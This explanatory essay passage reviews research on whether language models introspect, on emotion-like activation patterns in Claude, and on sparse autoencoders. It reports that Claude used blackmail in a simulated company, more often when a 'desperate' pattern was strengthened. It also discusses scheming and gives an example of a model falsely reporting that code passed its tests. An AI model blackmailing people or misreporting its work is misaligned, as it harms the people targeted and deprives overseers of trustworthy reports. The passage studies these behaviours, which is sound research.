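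Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was made at the best stage and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. If half the trials had contained an injection, Claude would have been right in about 60 per cent of all trials, compared with 50 per cent for a model that always said no. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

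In another experiment, which did not mention injections, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. Claude was evidently using its earlier internal activity to decide what it had intended. Its answer was right about what that activity contained, but it wrongly treated the injected pattern as its own.

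The same result can count as introspection under one definition and fail under another.

| Result | Accurate, and caused by the state described | More reliable than an outsider at the same cost | Accurate, caused by the state, internal, and registered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's account of writing a poem | no | no | no |
| A correct guess at the temperature from the model's own sentence | yes | no | no |
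| A correct prediction of the model's own answer | unclear | perhaps | no |
| Correctly naming an injected word | yes | probably | yes, but only indirect evidence for the last condition |

Lindsey prefers to call successful self-prediction "self-modeling", because it concerns how the model would behave rather than its current state. People who disagree about whether models introspect may therefore agree about every experiment in the table.

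### Noticing that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models that anyone can download. One of them, Qwen, reported an injection in 54 per cent of its usable answers at the most sensitive stage, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent at any stage. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guesses. They count detecting an injection as a kind of introspection, whereas Lindsey also required the right word, so the success rate depends heavily on which rule is used.

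Some of Qwen's positive answers came from a readiness to agree. At one setting, an injection led it 29 per cent of the time to report feeling as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so a readiness to agree does not explain the whole result.

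Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even accurate detection of injections would be enough to show introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers inside a network were unusually large. It would detect injections without tracking its own state in any interesting sense. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its state as its own, not merely react to it.

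To see what the models were reacting to, the researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing. Two models that had passed the ordinary test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "text manipulation" was one of the possible answers, they could not tell these trials from real injections, so they may have been reacting to anything unusual.

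This is a good reason not to say that the models detect injections as such, but weaker evidence that they cannot introspect. A person who has unknowingly drunk strong coffee might correctly notice that their thoughts are racing but wrongly blame a stressful email. Singh and colleagues accept that this can happen, and claim only that the existing tests do not establish introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise argues that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection.

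In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that detect injections. In the model Gemma, some parts respond to an injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". Before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The trained assistant made no false reports but reported only 10.8 per cent of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity involved in refusing requests, it reported 63.8 per cent, and false reports rose to 7.3 per cent.

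The assistant may have been registering many of the injections while its training made it deny having thoughts. Titchener's critics raised a similar worry about his observers, whose training might have changed their descriptions more than their experience. Macar and colleagues at least knew which trials contained an injection, so they could count the errors.

### Reports with a known answer

Researchers can also train a model to act on hidden preferences and then ask it to report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had hidden numbers for how much price, noise and other features mattered. During training, the model saw only which machine to choose. Later, in a separate conversation, the researchers asked it for the numbers.

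Partway through training, the model already chose well, and the preferences implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden ones. But its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are accurate and arise from the process they describe. They therefore checked which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The same stage of processing mattered most for both tasks in models whose reports were accurate, but not in the others. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This comparison offers a way to check a report without knowing whether it is true, which the psychologists at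 Cornell and Würzburg lacked. Atkinson and colleagues have so far shown it only for simple preferences they had trained into the models.

These reports may still not be introspection under Lindsey's definition. The model may be reporting stored knowledge of its preferences without monitoring what it is doing now, as Singh and colleagues note about an earlier study with the same design. Likewise, a person can correctly say that they prefer quiet washing machines without observing anything in their mind at that moment.

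### Emotion concepts and emotions

Researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes their results and asks whether these patterns do what emotions do in living things. The claim that Claude "has emotions" could mean that it represents emotion concepts, that these representations affect its behavior, or that it feels something.

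There is good evidence that the model represents emotion concepts, since its internal patterns follow how pleasant or unpleasant a conversation is. We would also expect this of a system that predicts text, because continuing a story about a frightened child requires keeping track of the child's fear, which a novelist can do without being frightened.

There is also good evidence that the patterns affect behaviour. In a simulated company, Claude used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and weakened the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72 per cent. Doing the reverse reduced it to zero. The researchers call such states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion.

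But the states may not be Claude's own in the way a person's fear is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a concept can change a model's text because the model uses it to predict text. Strengthening the concept "desperate" might make Claude write what a desperate character would do. There would be better evidence that a state is Claude's own if it followed the model's own successes and failures and if human emotion concepts in the training text could not fully explain it.

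Researchers could have a model read about a programmer whose code keeps failing, and separately have the model's own code fail repeatedly. If the same internal pattern appeared in both cases and had the same effects, it would look like a general representation of desperation. If a pattern appeared only after the model's own failures and changed how it approached the next task, it would be closer to an emotion of the model's own.

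None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and asking Claude does not settle the matter. In some trials, Claude claimed an emotional response to an injected thought, but Lindsey noted that his experiment could not check whether anything in the model corresponded to that claim.

Whether a state that isn't felt can be called an emotion depends on the theory of emotion. James thought fear was the experience of bodily changes such as a racing heart and trembling, so on his theory a model without a body cannot be afraid. A model might be afraid if fear is any state that registers a threat and prepares a response. People who accept all the same results can still disagree about the word, and agreeing on it would not settle whether Claude feels anything.

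### Scheming and the ape-language experiments

"Scheming" also describes both what a model does and why. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) define it as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, which conflict with what people want from the system. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They say the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

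In one anecdote from that time, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan or signed about the water and then the bird, and nobody could tell which from one occasion. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with another chimpanzee, Nim, later studied video recordings and concluded that Nim had often copied his teachers' signs.

Similarly, a model that writes "I must hide this from the developers" may be pursuing a secret goal, or it may be continuing the kind of story the researchers began in their prompt.

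Even "deception", a simpler word, has to be defined before anyone can count cases of it. Suppose a model reports on 100 programming tasks, and 30 of its reports falsely say that the code passed its tests. If any false statement counts as deception, the rate is 30 per cent. But in 12 of those cases the model never received the test results. If deception requires that it had them, the rate is 18 per cent. Researchers might also require the false statement to serve some purpose. To test for one, they could rerun the 18 tasks where the model had the results, after telling it that failing a test carries no penalty. If it then reports 6 of the failures honestly, only those 6 cases clearly suggest that it was trying to avoid the penalty. Showing that it was scheming would take more evidence, because scheming also involves hiding a goal that people did not want it to have.

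Researchers who study scheming can reply that their evidence need not be anecdotal. They can run a scenario hundreds of times and change one detail, and in its blackmail experiment Anthropic also changed the model's internal activity. Terrace could do none of these things with Nim. The researchers can also reply that blackmail harms its victim whether or not the model has a goal.

The explanation for a model's blackmail does not change the harm, but it matters for predicting what the model will do next. If the model was following a familiar story, it may behave well in situations that do not resemble one. If it was pursuing a goal, it may try something else when one opportunity for blackmail is removed. Summerfield and colleagues therefore have a practical as well as a scientific reason to ask for a better theory.

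### Splitting a network's activity into features

Desperation in Claude may be a single pattern of activity or several. Researchers trying to identify the components of a network's activity face a problem much like Titchener's. Examining the network's individual units does not help much, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity as a combination of simpler patterns, or features.

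Call the activity at one point in the network x. It is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each feature has a fixed direction, d, which is a list of the same length. For any given x, the autoencoder assigns each feature a strength, f, which is zero or positive, and rebuilds the activity as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant starting point. In a common version, training adjusts the directions, and the way the autoencoder assigns strengths, to make the following total as small as possible:

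(size of x − x̂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part measures how much the rebuilt activity differs from the original. The second part penalizes the use of features, which keeps most of them at zero for any one piece of text. Researchers choose the number of features before training starts. After training, they look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "red".

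A larger autoencoder can include things that a smaller one had no room for, and it can replace general features with more specific ones. Suppose a model's activity when it reads "red apple" is the sum of a "red" direction and an "apple" direction, which are at right angles and each have length 1. Using both features at a strength of 1 gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "red apple" feature, pointing midway between the two, would rebuild the same activity at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

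With ten colours and ten fruits, an autoencoder limited to 20 features can have one for each colour and one for each fruit. An autoencoder with 100 features can have one for every combination, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. Similarly, Külpe treated pink as a hue with a certain brightness, while Titchener listed it separately.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether this method yields one complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some of these improved the rebuilt activity, so the smaller autoencoder's list was incomplete. They also trained another autoencoder on the directions of the features, and found that features from a large autoencoder could often be split into features from a smaller one, as "red apple" can be split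 into "red" and "apple".

So a small list leaves things out, and a large one contains items that can be divided. This shows that sparse autoencoders do not reliably find basic units, though networks may still have them. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for another method or choose a list size that suits the task. For example, a researcher may need a very specific feature to stop a model discussing one particular poison, but may prefer broader features when studying how it handles chemistry in general.

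Researchers studying networks have better ways to settle such questions than Külpe and Titchener had. They can copy a network, give it the same text, and get essentially the same activity each time. Two laboratories that disagree can therefore examine the same network, whereas Titchener at Cornell could not directly examine the experiences of Külpe's observers in Würzburg. Researchers can also change a network's activity and measure the effect. If removing the activity thought to represent "red" disrupted a model's answers about red apples, red cars and red wine alike, that would be evidence that the model uses a general representation of red.

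These experiments also may not show whether a pattern is one concept or a mixture of several. Pushing a network's activity one unit along the "red apple" direction also pushes it about 0.7 units along "red" and 0.7 along "apple", so the push may affect the model's answers whether the model uses "red apple" as a single concept or as two. Similarly, strengthening Claude's "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, but that pattern could be a mixture of, say, urgency and hopelessness, and only one of them might be responsible.
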